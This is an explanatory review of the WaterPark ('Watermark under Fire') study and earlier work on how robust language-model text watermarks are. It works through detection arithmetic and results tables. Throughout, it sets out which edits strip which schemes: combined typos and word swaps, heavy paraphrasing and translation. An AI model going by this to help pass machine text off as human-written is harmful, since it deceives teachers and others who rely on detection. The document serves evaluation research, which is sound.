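# The WaterPark study of language model watermark robustness

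## How text watermarks work, and what was believed about them before November 2024

WaterPark is a software platform for testing whether watermarks in machine-written text survive editing. In *Watermark under Fire*, first posted in November 2024, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to test a set of published watermarking schemes against the same edits and rewrites. They concluded that a few design choices largely determine which kinds of editing erase a scheme's signal, and that much of the earlier published work on robustness needed correcting.

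A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices that readers don't notice but anyone with the right secret key can test for. Watermarks appeal to schools that check essays and to developers who want to avoid training new models on the output of old ones. An alternative is a classifier trained to tell human prose from machine prose, but classifiers get less reliable as models write better. With a watermark, the key holder can calculate how often unwatermarked text would match the pattern by chance. However, people can weaken or remove a watermark by changing the words.

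### Sampling, keys and detectors

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. A watermarking scheme uses a secret key to generate numbers that look random to anyone without the key, then uses those numbers to change the probabilities or to determine which token is picked. The detector recomputes the numbers with the same key and measures whether the text matches them more closely than expected by chance. Most detectors don't need the prompt or the model.

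These watermarks depend on the model having some real choice of token. If it gives one token a probability of 99%, there is almost no room for a signal. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) measured this room as one minus the average probability that the model had given to the tokens it produced. The result was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, which simply continue a text, but only 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, which was tuned to follow instructions. A watermark that looks strong on a model that continues text may therefore be much weaker on an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use.

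A detector can miss a watermarked text or flag one that has no watermark. Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags a fixed share of unwatermarked texts, such as 1%, and then measure the share of watermarked texts it catches. WaterPark's main measure is this true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). Even at 1%, a teacher who checks 300 honest essays should expect the detector to wrongly flag about three.

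### Three design choices

Liang and colleagues sort schemes by three choices. The first is context dependency, or what the keyed random numbers at each token depend on. In what they call text-dependent schemes, such as TGRL (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023), the numbers depend on the preceding token or tokens. TGRL uses the key and those tokens to mark part of the vocabulary as a "green list", which changes at every step. UG (short for Unigram), which Zhao, Ananth and colleagues proposed in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023), is context-free: it draws one green list and uses it throughout. RDF, the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, is index-dependent, because its numbers depend on the token's position in a long prearranged sequence.

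The generation strategy is how the scheme acts on the probabilities. TGRL and UG use a distribution shift. They add a constant δ to the logit of every green token before the conversion to probabilities, so that the new probability of a token v is

p′(v) = exp(ℓ(v) + δ·g(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u) + δ·g(u)),

where ℓ is the logit, g is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With δ = 2 the odds of a green token rise about 7.4-fold. If the model is undecided and a quarter of the probability lies on green tokens, the shift lifts that quarter to 71%. If the model is 99% sure of a token that happens not to be green, the green share climbs from 1% to only 7%, and the model nearly always writes what it would have written anyway.

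GO, which Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner devised, and the stronger version of RDF use a distribution transform. The key gives every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and the scheme picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's ordinary probability. Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the key assigns them 0.5 and 0.9. The first gets 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 and the second 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70, so the scheme picks the less likely token. Averaged over random keys, however, each token is chosen with its ordinary probability. (The token with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p, which is an exponential random variable with rate p, and the probability that a given token has the smallest value is p.) The chosen tokens tend to have r close to 1, while in unrelated text r averages one half. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the text,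 a sum that grows quickly when many values are near 1.

UB (Hu and colleagues, 2024) and DIP (Wu and colleagues, 2024) use a third method, distribution reweight. They use the key to shift probability between tokens so that the average over keys equals the original distribution. UB makes drastic shifts, such as ruling out half the vocabulary at a step.

To detect a watermark, most schemes score each token and add up the scores. UB's detector compares the text's probabilities with those of the original model. UPV (Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network both to set the signal and to recognize it, while SIR (Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one only to set the signal.

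| Scheme | Context dependency | Generation strategy | Detection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGRL | text-dependent | distribution shift | per-token scores |
| UG | context-free | distribution shift | per-token scores |
| GO | text-dependent | distribution transform | per-token scores |
| RDF | index-dependent | distribution transform | per-token scores after alignment |
| UB | text-dependent | distribution reweight | comparison with the original model |
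| DIP | text-dependent | distribution reweight | per-token scores |
| UPV | text-dependent | distribution shift | trained classifier |
| SIR | text-dependent | distribution shift | per-token scores |

RDF ties its random numbers to positions in the text, so deleting one word near the start moves every later word out of step with its number, and a simple sum over the text would miss the watermark. RDF's detector therefore aligns the text with the key sequence by sliding one along the other, measuring how well they match at every offset, and keeping the best fit. A more tolerant version, the edit score, can also skip a token or a number for a small penalty, much as a spell-checker matches a misspelled word to the right one. To judge whether the best fit is good enough, the detector repeats the search with fresh random sequences and counts how often they fit as well as the real one. The search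 takes a lot of computation, which grows with the length of the key sequence.

### One detection by hand

The detector for a green-list scheme is simple enough to run on paper. Let n be the number of tokens in the text, γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and G the number of green tokens that the detector counts. The score is

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)),

that is, the surplus of green tokens over chance, in standard deviations. Take a list covering 25% of the vocabulary and a text of 200 tokens. Chance gives 50 green tokens with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the text contains 100, then z = (100 − 50)/6.1 ≈ 8.2. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.33, because a normally distributed score exceeds that value one time in a hundred. A count of 65 would already have been enough.

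Suppose someone replaces a quarter of the tokens, picked at random, with words that are green no more often than chance. Under UG, each replacement removes only the signal of the token it replaces. The 150 surviving tokens still contribute about 75 green ones and the 50 new tokens about 12, so z falls to 6.1. Under TGRL with a one-token context, a token keeps its signal only if the token before it also survives. This is true of about 56% of tokens, so z falls to 4.6. If half the tokens are replaced, the expected score is 4.1 for UG, which is still detectable, and 2.0 for TGRL, which is below the threshold.

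Dilution weakens detection differently, without changing any watermarked words. If someone places the original 200 tokens inside 1,800 tokens of ordinary prose, the surplus is still 50 green tokens, but the standard deviation grows to 19.4, so z drops to 2.6.

The formula assumes that words in an unwatermarked text land on the green list independently, at the rate γ. A permanent list makes this assumption less reliable, because a text that keeps repeating a few green words will score high even if it has no watermark. Zhao and colleagues prove that UG's error rates shrink quickly as a text gets longer and more diverse, and diversity matters as much as length.

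### What the designers claimed

Zhao and colleagues designed UG to be robust. They stated as a theorem that, except with some small probability, making a flagged text escape detection takes at least a certain number of edits, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a token. By their analysis, UG tolerates twice as many edits as TGRL. This fits the arithmetic above, since a changed word affects one score in UG and up to two in TGRL. In experiments on three language models and two datasets, they also reported better detection and better resistance to attack than the baseline. In one example from LLaMA-13B, the watermarked passage scored z = 11.1 with hardly any loss of fluency on a standard measure.

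Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee covers only a limited number of edits, and that a paraphrase can change most of the words while keeping the meaning. They also noted that because the list is fixed, someone who collects enough output may work out which words are green. They judged this risk acceptable because the attack is hard without access to the original model, and they suggested changing the list from time to time.

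In their table of earlier conclusions, Liang and colleagues wrongly credit *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) with the judgement that UG is not robust because it ignores context. Piet and colleagues treat UG as a corner case in which the window of preceding tokens shrinks to zero, and they leave it out of their main comparison between text-dependent and position-based randomness. They do report that widening the window lowers resistance to tampering, which if anything favors UG. So there was no real disagreement about UG for a later study to settle.

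The claims for RDF rest on more varied tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues had OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B continue passages of news-like web text, then randomly replaced, inserted or deleted tokens. Their stronger version could still detect the watermark at the 1% significance level from 35 tokens after random edits to 40 to 50% of the tokens. The edit score was about as robust as plain alignment to replacements but far more robust to insertions and deletions, as one would expect from a method that allows gaps. They also translated texts into French or Russian and back. Translation through Russian weakened the watermark more, and only the edit-score version remained reliably detectable afterward.

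Those results are good, but Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test a model built for paraphrasing, and they warned that other automated rewriting might remove the watermark far more effectively than their translations did. Results were also weaker on Alpaca-7B, where the responses had a median length of around 100 tokens and only about a quarter were detectable at the 1% level, even before any editing. TGRL did noticeably better there because it distorts the model's choices to make extra room for its signal, whereas RDF is meant to leave the distribution of the text unchanged.

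Liang and colleagues summarize the remaining claims. UPV was reputed to produce few false positives and to withstand paraphrase better than TGRL, and its designers held that a trained detector resists rewriting better than per-token scores do. SIR's designers also claimed resistance to paraphrase. UB was said to withstand word substitution better than TGRL, which is a little surprising because both schemes depend on the preceding words. Liang and colleagues went on to dispute the claims about all three schemes, in whole or in part.

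### The earlier benchmarks

By 2024 several groups had tried to compare schemes under the same conditions. WaterBench (Tu and colleagues, 2023) focused on how effectively schemes mark text. MarkLLM (Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a shared toolkit for comparing detectability, text quality and basic robustness. Such comparisons can rank whole schemes but can't easily explain the ranking. RDF and TGRL, for example, differ in all three design choices, so a gap between their results could come from any of them.

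*Mark My Words* came closer to an explanation than Liang and colleagues suggest in describing it as mainly a test of TGRL. Piet and colleagues had already split schemes into a source of randomness, a sampling rule and a score, and noted that these could be mixed freely. They tested more than 1,200 combinations of schemes and settings by having Llama-2-7B-chat write book reports, short stories and fake news articles. For each combination, they measured text quality, the number of tokens needed for detection at a 2% false positive rate, and resistance to simple attacks such as typos, synonyms and translation. TGRL's distribution shift with a three-token window performed best, with detection possible from roughly 60 to 80 tokens at common settings, and Piet and colleagues declared watermarks ready for deployment.

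That verdict seems to conflict with the results for RDF, probably in part because the papers used different settings. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran TGRL with δ no higher than 2. Piet and colleagues recommended a δ between 2.5 and 5, depending on how much randomness the model uses in sampling, and a green list twice as large. The higher δ leaves a much stronger signal, so the two papers were in effect testing different watermarks.

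Piet and colleagues also could not say which design fails against which kind of edit. They combined the attacks into a single figure for tamper-resistance, and left paraphrasing out of the basic version because it needs large or proprietary models. When they compared text-dependent with position-based randomness, they asked which needed fewer tokens for detection and required only a modest minimum of robustness from both. They examined paraphrasing more closely for only the two best performers, and found that rewriting by GPT-3.5 removed the watermark at least 60% of the time. Both schemes were text-dependent, so the result does not show whether UG or RDF would have resisted paraphrasing better. The study considered only schemes published before August 2023 and did not cover UB, DIP or SIR.

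## The first WaterPark results, November 2024

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first titled the study *WaterPark*. They asked how well different watermarking schemes survive changes to the text, how much each design choice matters, and how to run a watermark when other people are trying to remove it. Four of the five authors worked at Stony Brook University and the fifth, Shouling Ji, at Zhejiang University.

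### Set-up and threat model

The platform included ten schemes. Eight are in the table of design choices, and the other two, CTWL and MPAC, hide a short message in the text instead of a plain yes-or-no mark. Liang and colleagues counted 12 kinds of attack, although their list has 11 entries. They published no results for DIP or MPAC. They used two language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama2-7B-chat, and two datasets, C4 and HC3. C4 provides web text for the model to continue, and HC3 provides questions for it to answer. For each scheme, they generated texts from 1,000 prompts and used human responses to the same prompts as the unwatermarked texts.

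The adversary in their threat model has samples of watermarked and unwatermarked text, but has neither the key nor access to the detector, and so can't check whether an edit worked. The altered text must escape detection and still mean the same thing. They also assume that any language model the adversary uses is weaker than the one that wrote the text, because someone with a better model could have it write the text in the first place. (They did try rewriting by ChatGPT, as a case that may fall outside this model.)

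WaterPark ran each scheme with default settings based on that scheme's official documentation, so it compared the schemes under unequal settings. TGRL's green list covered 25% of the vocabulary and UG's covered 50%, both with δ = 2. GO seeded its random numbers with the three preceding tokens.

The November version showed the robustness results as charts. A December 2024 revision added the numbers for OPT-1.3B on C4, and the June 2025 version repeats them without UB's row. The table shows a selection of these numbers, each the share of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false positive rate. CP3-25 means three watermarked passages, each a quarter of the whole, inserted into ordinary text. DP-40 means a rewrite by Dipper, a paraphrasing language model, with lexical change set to 40. "Translated" means translated into French and back.

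| Scheme | Unedited | Lowercased | Words swapped | Typos | Synonyms | CP3-25 | DP-40 | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGRL | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.874 | 0.788 | 0.996 | 0.836 | 0.858 | 0.652 |
| UG | 0.964 | 0.879 | 0.956 | 0.884 | 0.965 | 0.534 | 0.916 | 0.658 |
| RDF | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.951 | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.154 |
| GO | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.920 | 0.852 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.847 | 0.928 |
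| UB | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.030 | 0.088 | 0.992 | 0.410 | 0.149 | 0.306 |
| SIR | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.932 | 0.566 | 0.936 | 0.466 | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| UPV | 0.776 | 0.685 | 0.667 | 0.355 | 0.764 | 0.450 | 0.057 | 0.006 |

UPV misses more than a fifth of watermarked texts before anyone edits them, although every scheme scores above 0.9 according to the accompanying text. Its later scores are best judged against that low starting point.

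### Changes of form and changes of word

The mildest alterations, which Liang and colleagues call linguistic variation, are putting everything in lower case and contracting or expanding phrases ("I am" to "I'm" and back). Contractions and expansions made almost no difference to any scheme. Lowercasing did a little more damage, with UPV losing 0.091 and UG 0.085. Liang's group describe UPV as the only scheme at all susceptible and blame its neural detector, which relies on general features of the text. But UG lost nearly as much, so the neural detector can hardly be the main reason. A capitalized word and its lower-case form are often different tokens, which is enough to disturb a green list too.

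However, *EntroBench* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that everyday editing can weaken watermarks substantially, even when people are not trying to hide a text's origin.

Lexical editing changes or moves individual words. In a text-dependent scheme, an edit changes the tokens from which the detector recomputes its random numbers, so those numbers no longer match the ones used to generate the text. If each random number depends on the previous h tokens, changing one token can disturb up to h + 1 scores, its own and those of the next h tokens. In a context-free scheme, it disturbs only one score.

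Robustness falls quickly as the window grows. Suppose someone changes a share q of the tokens at random. A token's score survives only if that token and the h tokens before it are unchanged, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(h+1). With a quarter of the tokens changed, a one-token window preserves 56% of the signal, as in the earlier example, but a three-token window preserves only 32%, and the z-score of the text that scored 8.2 falls to about 2.6. Kuditipudi and colleagues had already warned that larger windows hurt robustness for this reason.

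The damage is "up to" h + 1 because some schemes reduce it. GO feeds the whole window into its random number generator, so any change inside the window changes the result. TGRL can instead turn each token in the window into a number and use only the smallest to set the seed. With a window of three, replacing one token then changes the seed only half the time, because the smallest of the four numbers (the three old ones and the new one) must belong to either the removed token or its replacement for the seed to change.

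Word swaps test this account because they change the order of the words but not the words themselves. UG's score depends on which tokens are in the text and hardly at all on their order, so swaps should barely change it, and it fell only from 0.964 to 0.956. TGRL's fell by 0.118 and GO's by 0.078. Typos hurt nearly every scheme more, since a misspelled word often splits into several unfamiliar tokens. RDF, whose detector can skip inserted tokens, scored highest with typos, at 0.961.

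UB's collapse is harder to explain. Liang and colleagues attribute it to "hard" changes to the probabilities, such as rejecting half the vocabulary, which they expect to make any mismatch worse. But their list of settings shows that they ran a different variant of UB, which gives a single token a probability of 1. GO's choice of token is just as fixed once the key and the context are known, and GO still scored 0.920 after swaps. UB's detector seems a likelier cause. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between a token's watermarked and original probabilities. Unless the detector uses a more tolerant variant, a token that the watermark would have ruled out scores minus infinity, so a few mismatches could outweigh many matches.

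We can learn very little from the synonym test. TGRL's detection rate rose slightly after it, and even UB's stayed at 0.992. The test most likely replaced too few words to make detection much harder for any of the schemes.

### Dilution

To test text mixing, Liang and colleagues inserted watermarked passages into human-written text on the same prompt. When one watermarked passage made up a tenth of the text, the highest score was GO's 0.181. When three quarters of the text was watermarked, GO scored 0.992, RDF 0.974, TGRL 0.836 and UG 0.534.

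The earlier 200-token text, with a 25% green list and 100 green tokens, scores z = 8.2. If only 20 of its 200 tokens carried the watermark, they would contribute about 10 green tokens and the other 180 would contribute about 45. The count would be 55, against the 50 expected by chance, and z would be about 0.8. If 150 tokens carried the watermark, the count would be about 87.5 and z about 6.1. At a fixed length, the score falls in proportion to the watermarked share, and this text would drop below the 1% threshold of 2.33 once the share fell under about 28%. A longer document could be detected with a smaller share.

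TGRL's results follow this pattern, though at a lower level. A single passage making up a quarter of the text should have an expected score of 2.0 and clear the threshold roughly four times in ten, but TGRL's actual rate was 0.126. The real texts presumably carried a weaker signal than the worked example, or varied more.

GO and RDF withstand dilution better because they put more signal into each token. Their choice of token is fixed once the key's random numbers are given, whereas a green-list scheme makes some tokens more likely but still picks at random. Liang and colleagues found the same difference when they varied the length of unedited texts. With only 20 tokens, the detectors caught all the GO and RDF texts but about half the UG texts.

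Much of the gap between 0.836 and 0.534 could come from the size of the green list, which anyone running UG can change, rather than from UG's ignoring context. When a model spreads its probability evenly, TGRL's settings raise the green share from 25% to 71%, and UG's raise it from 50% to 88%. That is a signal of 1.07 standard deviations per token for TGRL and 0.76 for UG.

Liang's group again attribute UB's result to a mismatch with the preceding tokens. But a pasted passage keeps its internal order, so the context is wrong only for a few tokens at each join. For UPV, they argue that the inserted prose disturbs the overall features its classifier relies on, which seems plausible.

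### Paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase replaces words and rearranges them at the same time. At DP-40, RDF scored 0.962 and UG 0.916, ahead of TGRL (0.858), GO (0.847) and SIR (0.814). UB and UPV did far worse. Liang and colleagues attribute this to context dependency: UG ignores the preceding tokens and RDF uses position, so rewriting nearby tokens does less harm. At the lighter setting of 20, GO (0.971) and TGRL (0.952) were slightly ahead of UG (0.940).

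Liang and colleagues then ran Dipper at higher settings. The first versions of the paper showed these results in a chart, and they later published the numbers. In the column headings, the second number is the setting for how much Dipper reorders the text.

| Scheme | DP-20 | DP-40 | DP-60 | DP-40-20 | DP-60-20 | DP-60-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UG | 0.940 | 0.916 | 0.848 | 0.894 | 0.846 | 0.789 |
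| RDF | 0.988 | 0.962 | 0.840 | 0.914 | 0.686 | 0.714 |
| TGRL | 0.952 | 0.858 | 0.550 | 0.746 | 0.406 | 0.546 |
| GO | 0.971 | 0.847 | 0.500 | 0.785 | 0.378 | 0.460 |
| SIR | 0.902 | 0.814 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| UB | 0.461 | 0.149 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| UPV | 0.296 | 0.057 | 0.645 | 0.742 | 0.630 | 0.606 |

Under heavy rewriting, context-free watermarks hold up best, followed by index-dependent and then text-dependent ones, with UPV as the exception. At DP-60-20, UG still detects 85% of texts and RDF 69%, against 41% for TGRL and 2% for UB. This is the best evidence in the first study for the claim about context. GO's strong signal protected it well against dilution but helps little once most of its three-token windows contain a changed word.

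Some results fit less well with a gradual loss of signal. TGRL, GO and RDF all score higher at DP-60-40 than at DP-60-20, although the text should be more scrambled. TGRL rises by 14 points, which is too much to be sampling error, since that would be under two points on 1,000 texts. Perhaps a higher setting doesn't reliably produce a more thorough rewrite. SIR drops from 0.814 to 0.065 when a little reordering is added to the same amount of word change, a much sharper fall than a gradual loss would produce.

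UPV's watermark was more detectable after heavy paraphrasing than after light paraphrasing, so its scores make no sense as a measure of how much of the watermark survived. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the instability of UPV's neural network and say that repeated runs confirmed it. The classifier may instead have been responding to Dipper's prose style. The unwatermarked texts were human responses, and if those weren't paraphrased, a detector that flagged any Dipper output would appear to have found a watermark. Running Dipper on the human texts as well would show whether this happened.

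Translation into French and back changed the ranking. The text-dependent schemes GO and SIR scored 0.928 and 0.818, while UG (0.658) did no better than TGRL (0.652), and RDF fell to 0.154. Context dependency alone therefore doesn't determine which schemes survive translation. Liang and colleagues say RDF failed because translation tends to shorten texts and its detector is very sensitive to shorter texts. That explanation fits poorly with the earlier tests, in which RDF's edit score remained reliable after translation into Russian and back.

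### Two small edits at once

GO survived typos and swaps separately, but not together. Liang and colleagues report each combination as a loss relative to one of its two edits, but they don't always make clear which one. For typos plus swaps, the loss was 0.834 for GO, 0.648 for TGRL, 0.267 for RDF and 0.080 for UG. Whichever edit is the baseline, GO ends up below 0.09 and UG above 0.80.

WaterPark suggests that typos disrupt how the text divides into tokens while swaps disrupt the order, so each makes the other worse. The mismatch arithmetic supports this. If each kind of edit disturbs a fifth of the tokens, a scheme with a three-token window keeps 41% of its signal after one edit and 17% after both. Its z-score falls from 8.2 to 3.3, which is still above the threshold, and then to 1.4, which is well below it. A context-free scheme would still have 64% of its signal after both edits, or z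 = 5.2, and UG does better because swaps hardly affect it. A scheme can therefore have a high detection rate after one edit but little margin left.

SIR and UPV failed under every combination of attacks. Contracting phrases did not lower SIR's score and swapping words lowered it by only 0.022, but doing both lowered it by 0.858. No mechanism in the study explains this drop, and an implementation fault is hard to rule out.

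### Verdicts on earlier claims

Liang and colleagues compared their results with seven conclusions from earlier work. They judged one conclusion consistent with their findings, four partly inconsistent and two inconsistent.

WaterPark consistently reports that RDF withstands substitutions better than TGRL. The typo scores support this (0.961 against 0.788), but TGRL was marginally ahead on synonyms, which test the claim most directly. The paper's conclusion about RDF's edit score is more qualified. The score tolerates local insertions and helps against lexical editing when the text's length stays fixed, but its advantage over GO's simple sum shrinks when the length varies. For instance, when three watermarked passages each made up a tenth of the text, GO scored 0.589 and RDF 0.396.

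One of the two rejected claims, which WaterPark attributes to *Mark My Words*, is that UG's context-free design makes it fragile. WaterPark's paraphrasing results instead agree with what UG's designers had reported. The other claim is that UB withstands substitution better than TGRL, but the two performed equally on the synonym test, and UB was far more vulnerable to paraphrasing.

SIR lived up to its reputation for resisting paraphrase only under lighter rewriting. Liang's group disputes the claims that UPV has a low false positive rate and outperforms TGRL under paraphrase. The detection rates above can't test the false positive claim, because they fix false positives at 1% for every scheme. The phrase "partly inconsistent" understates how far UPV fell behind TGRL at DP-40, where TGRL led by 0.858 to 0.057, though UPV recovered oddly at DP-60 and took the lead.

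### Length, predictable text and longer messages

Before any editing, most schemes detected nearly all watermarked texts longer than 100 tokens. They did less well on Llama2, whose next words are easier to predict. Llama2's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step) was about 6.15 on a sample of Wikipedia text, compared with 12.43 for OPT. The task also mattered more on Llama2, where UG's AUC, the chance that a watermarked text outscores an unwatermarked one, differed by 0.28 between C4 and HC3.

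CTWL, the multi-bit scheme, can record details such as which model generated a text and when. Liang and colleagues ran it with a 20-bit message, or one bit for every ten tokens in a 200-token text. It worked well on unedited OPT text, but copy-pasting brought detection close to zero, and typos, swaps, lowercasing, translation and Dipper all hurt it badly. On Llama2 its detection rate was very low even without edits, and on the HC3 questions it failed completely.

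## The 2025 revisions, and how far the design explanation held

Liang and colleagues revised the paper twice in 2025. In June they changed the title from *WaterPark* to *Watermark under Fire* and added a larger language model, Qwen2.5-14B, and three datasets: stories to complete, questions from a legal forum, and research papers to summarize. In September they added results for DIP, SynthID-Text (Google DeepMind's text watermark) and entropy-weighted detection (EWD), another way to score green-list text. The final version appeared in Findings of EMNLP 2025 in November. Its abstract still gives the totals as ten schemes and 12 attacks.

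The additions tested the design explanation more rigorously. In November 2024 the team had summarized it in a chart rating nine design options, such as index-dependent or distribution shift, as helpful, harmful or neutral against four kinds of editing. If those ratings are right, they should also hold for other language models and for new schemes with the same designs.

### The same schemes on other models

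In the 2025 text, Liang's group concluded that the schemes rank in the same order of robustness whatever the model or dataset, and that robustness therefore depends mainly on the algorithm. Their detection rates after paraphrasing by Dipper at DP-40, given in the table, don't support this.

| Scheme | OPT-1.3B | Llama | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UG | 0.916 | 0.633 | 0.877 |
| RDF | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.738 |
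| GO | 0.847 | 0.623 | 0.560 |
| TGRL | 0.858 | 0.334 | 0.485 |

RDF ranks first on OPT, last on Llama and second on Qwen. Of the six possible pairs among the four schemes, four change order between OPT and Llama. Three of those four involve RDF. The fourth is GO and TGRL, which were almost tied on OPT, so their reversal means little. UG beats both TGRL and GO on every model.

The first version of the paper was more accurate on this point. It reported that RDF did well on OPT but showed no significant resilience to paraphrasing on Llama. By 2025, the paper said that UG and RDF both consistently achieved high detection rates under paraphrasing.

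RDF's results after translation into French and back vary even more: 0.154 on OPT, 0.010 on Llama and 0.978 on Qwen. Liang and colleagues had blamed the low score on OPT on translation's tendency to shorten texts. But RDF detects nearly everything on Qwen, so this can't be a general weakness of the scheme unless translation left Qwen's texts close to full length. The Qwen score is closer to what Kuditipudi and colleagues found when they translated texts themselves. Perhaps the translation model dropped passages from OPT's looser prose, or perhaps something went wrong in the OPT and Llama runs. Comparing each model's text lengths before and after translation would help to settle the question.

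Some rankings did carry over from OPT to Llama. When Liang's group pasted watermarked passages into ordinary prose, GO and RDF remained the most detectable and the other schemes became almost undetectable, much as on OPT. UG also withstood word swaps far better than the other schemes on Llama. Pasting and word swaps are the edits with the simplest mechanisms. Paraphrase and translation change the choice, order and number of words all at once, and their results depend much more on the model.

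Part of the drop on Llama comes from a weaker watermark, since Llama's next words are easier to predict. On Qwen, the detectors caught 99.2% of TGRL's unedited texts on the C4 web text, 97.2% of UG's and 99.8% of both GO's and RDF's. These rates don't show how far the scores are above the detection threshold. Suppose unedited texts average z = 5 on one model and z = 8 on another. Their detection rates at the 1% threshold will be nearly identical, but an edit that halves the signal will lower the averages to 2.5 and 4.0. Nearly half of the first model's texts will then go undetected, while the second model's average will still be well above the threshold.

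The task also affects detection rates before any editing. With Qwen, TGRL detected over 99% of unedited summaries and completions but 92.6% of HC3 answers and 93.4% of legal answers. SIR fell from about 97% to 56.6% and 63.1%, while GO never dropped below 97.8%. Liang and colleagues suggest that technical terms and fixed expressions leave the model less choice when it answers questions, which is plausible. UPV did worst on summaries, at 40.0%, so its problem with Qwen extends beyond question answering, though Liang and colleagues count it among the schemes that question answering hurts most. *EntroBench* also reports that the trade-off between detectability and text quality varies with the task and with how predictable the text is.

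These figures are for unedited text, so they can't show that robustness rankings hold across tasks. In their guidelines for future research, Liang's group write that robustness varies across models and datasets, and they speculate that the watermark, the model's capability and the task interact in complex ways. This account fits their data much better than the claim of consistent rankings.

### The paired comparisons

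A ranking can't show which design choice caused it, so Liang and colleagues also compared schemes in pairs, which they called causal analysis. They acknowledged that the parts of a scheme are often hard to separate. UB's detector, for example, is so closely tied to its way of reweighting probabilities that neither can easily be replaced. In December 2024 they wrote that they had dealt with this by choosing pairs that differed in only one component, but three of the four pairs also differ in some other way.

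| Pair | Choice under test | Main finding | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGRL and UG | context dependency | UG holds up better under heavy paraphrasing | green list of 25% against 50% |
| TGRL and GO | generation strategy | GO withstands dilution better | scoring rule, seeding, strength of the shift |
| UPV with two detectors | detection method | per-token scores do better against light edits | nothing in the watermarked text |
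| RDF and GO | edit score or plain sum | RDF is slightly better against word edits, GO against some dilution | context dependency |

The comparison of TGRL with UG is still fairly persuasive. When a model has many plausible next tokens, TGRL's smaller green list gives more signal per token (1.07 standard deviations against 0.76, as calculated earlier), and the dilution results suggest that TGRL had the stronger signal on OPT. UG's larger list therefore put it at a disadvantage, which makes its lead under heavy paraphrasing more impressive.

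The same arithmetic can also explain when UG overtakes TGRL. If a share s of the tokens survives a rewrite, UG keeps about 0.76s per token. TGRL with a one-token window keeps about 1.07s², because the preceding token has to survive too. The two are equal when s is about 0.71. If DP-20 leaves roughly 80% of tokens in place, TGRL should be slightly ahead, at 0.68 against 0.61. If DP-40 leaves roughly 60%, UG should lead by 0.46 to 0.39. Liang and colleagues observed the same order on OPT. Dipper doesn't change tokens independently at random, so this arithmetic can't predict actual detection rates, but context dependency and list size together seem to explain this pair quite well.

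GO's advantage over TGRL under dilution could come from its strategy or from the mild setting used for TGRL. When the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, GO's expected surplus is 0.5 standard deviations per token, and TGRL's at δ = 2 is 0.33. TGRL's would rise to 0.43 at the strongest possible setting, which always selects a green token when one of the two is green. So more than half of the gap in this case comes from the value of δ, which an operator can raise with some loss of text quality.

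The strategy itself matters more when there are more candidates. A green-list score can count at most one green token per position, which limits the surplus to 1.73 standard deviations per token for a 25% list. GO's score has no such limit, and with 50 equally likely candidates it gains about 3.5 standard deviations per token. Liang's group are therefore right that a distribution transform can put more signal into each token, but the advantage they measured also reflects TGRL's setting, and its size depends on how predictable the text is.

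The two schemes in this pair also seed their random numbers differently, and GO's three-token window makes it easier to disrupt. This difference matters little for pasted passages but a great deal for typos and paraphrases, so comparing the two schemes can't isolate the effect of generation strategy on those edits.

UPV provides the cleanest comparison, because both of its detectors work on text from the same generator. Liang and colleagues found that the trained detector had no significant advantage under paraphrase, despite its designers' claims, and that the per-token version did better with misspellings and swaps. But this is only one scheme, and its trained detector behaved erratically throughout the study, so a better one might well do better.

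The comparison between RDF and GO is the weakest of the paired comparisons. Liang and colleagues present it as a test of the edit score, since both schemes use a distribution transform and add up per-token scores. But RDF is index-dependent and GO is text-dependent, the kind of difference that the rest of the paper treats as decisive. If RDF survives word edits better, either the edit score or the index dependence could be responsible. Kuditipudi's group had already run the better experiment by scoring RDF's texts with and without the edit score.

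### DIP, EWD and SynthID-Text

The results for the schemes and detector the team added in September are stronger evidence against the simple version of the design explanation. The table shows detection rates on Qwen after typos, and every scheme in it is text-dependent.

| Scheme and detector | Generation strategy | Detected after typos |
|---|---|---|
| GO | distribution transform | 0.956 |
| DIP | distribution reweight | 0.920 |
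| TGRL with EWD | distribution shift | 0.472 |
| TGRL | distribution shift | 0.222 |
| UB | distribution reweight | 0.033 |

The scores range from almost complete failure to almost complete success, so reliance on the preceding tokens doesn't by itself determine whether a watermark survives typos. It does make each typo damage more of the signal, but a scheme that starts with a strong signal can lose much of it and remain detectable.

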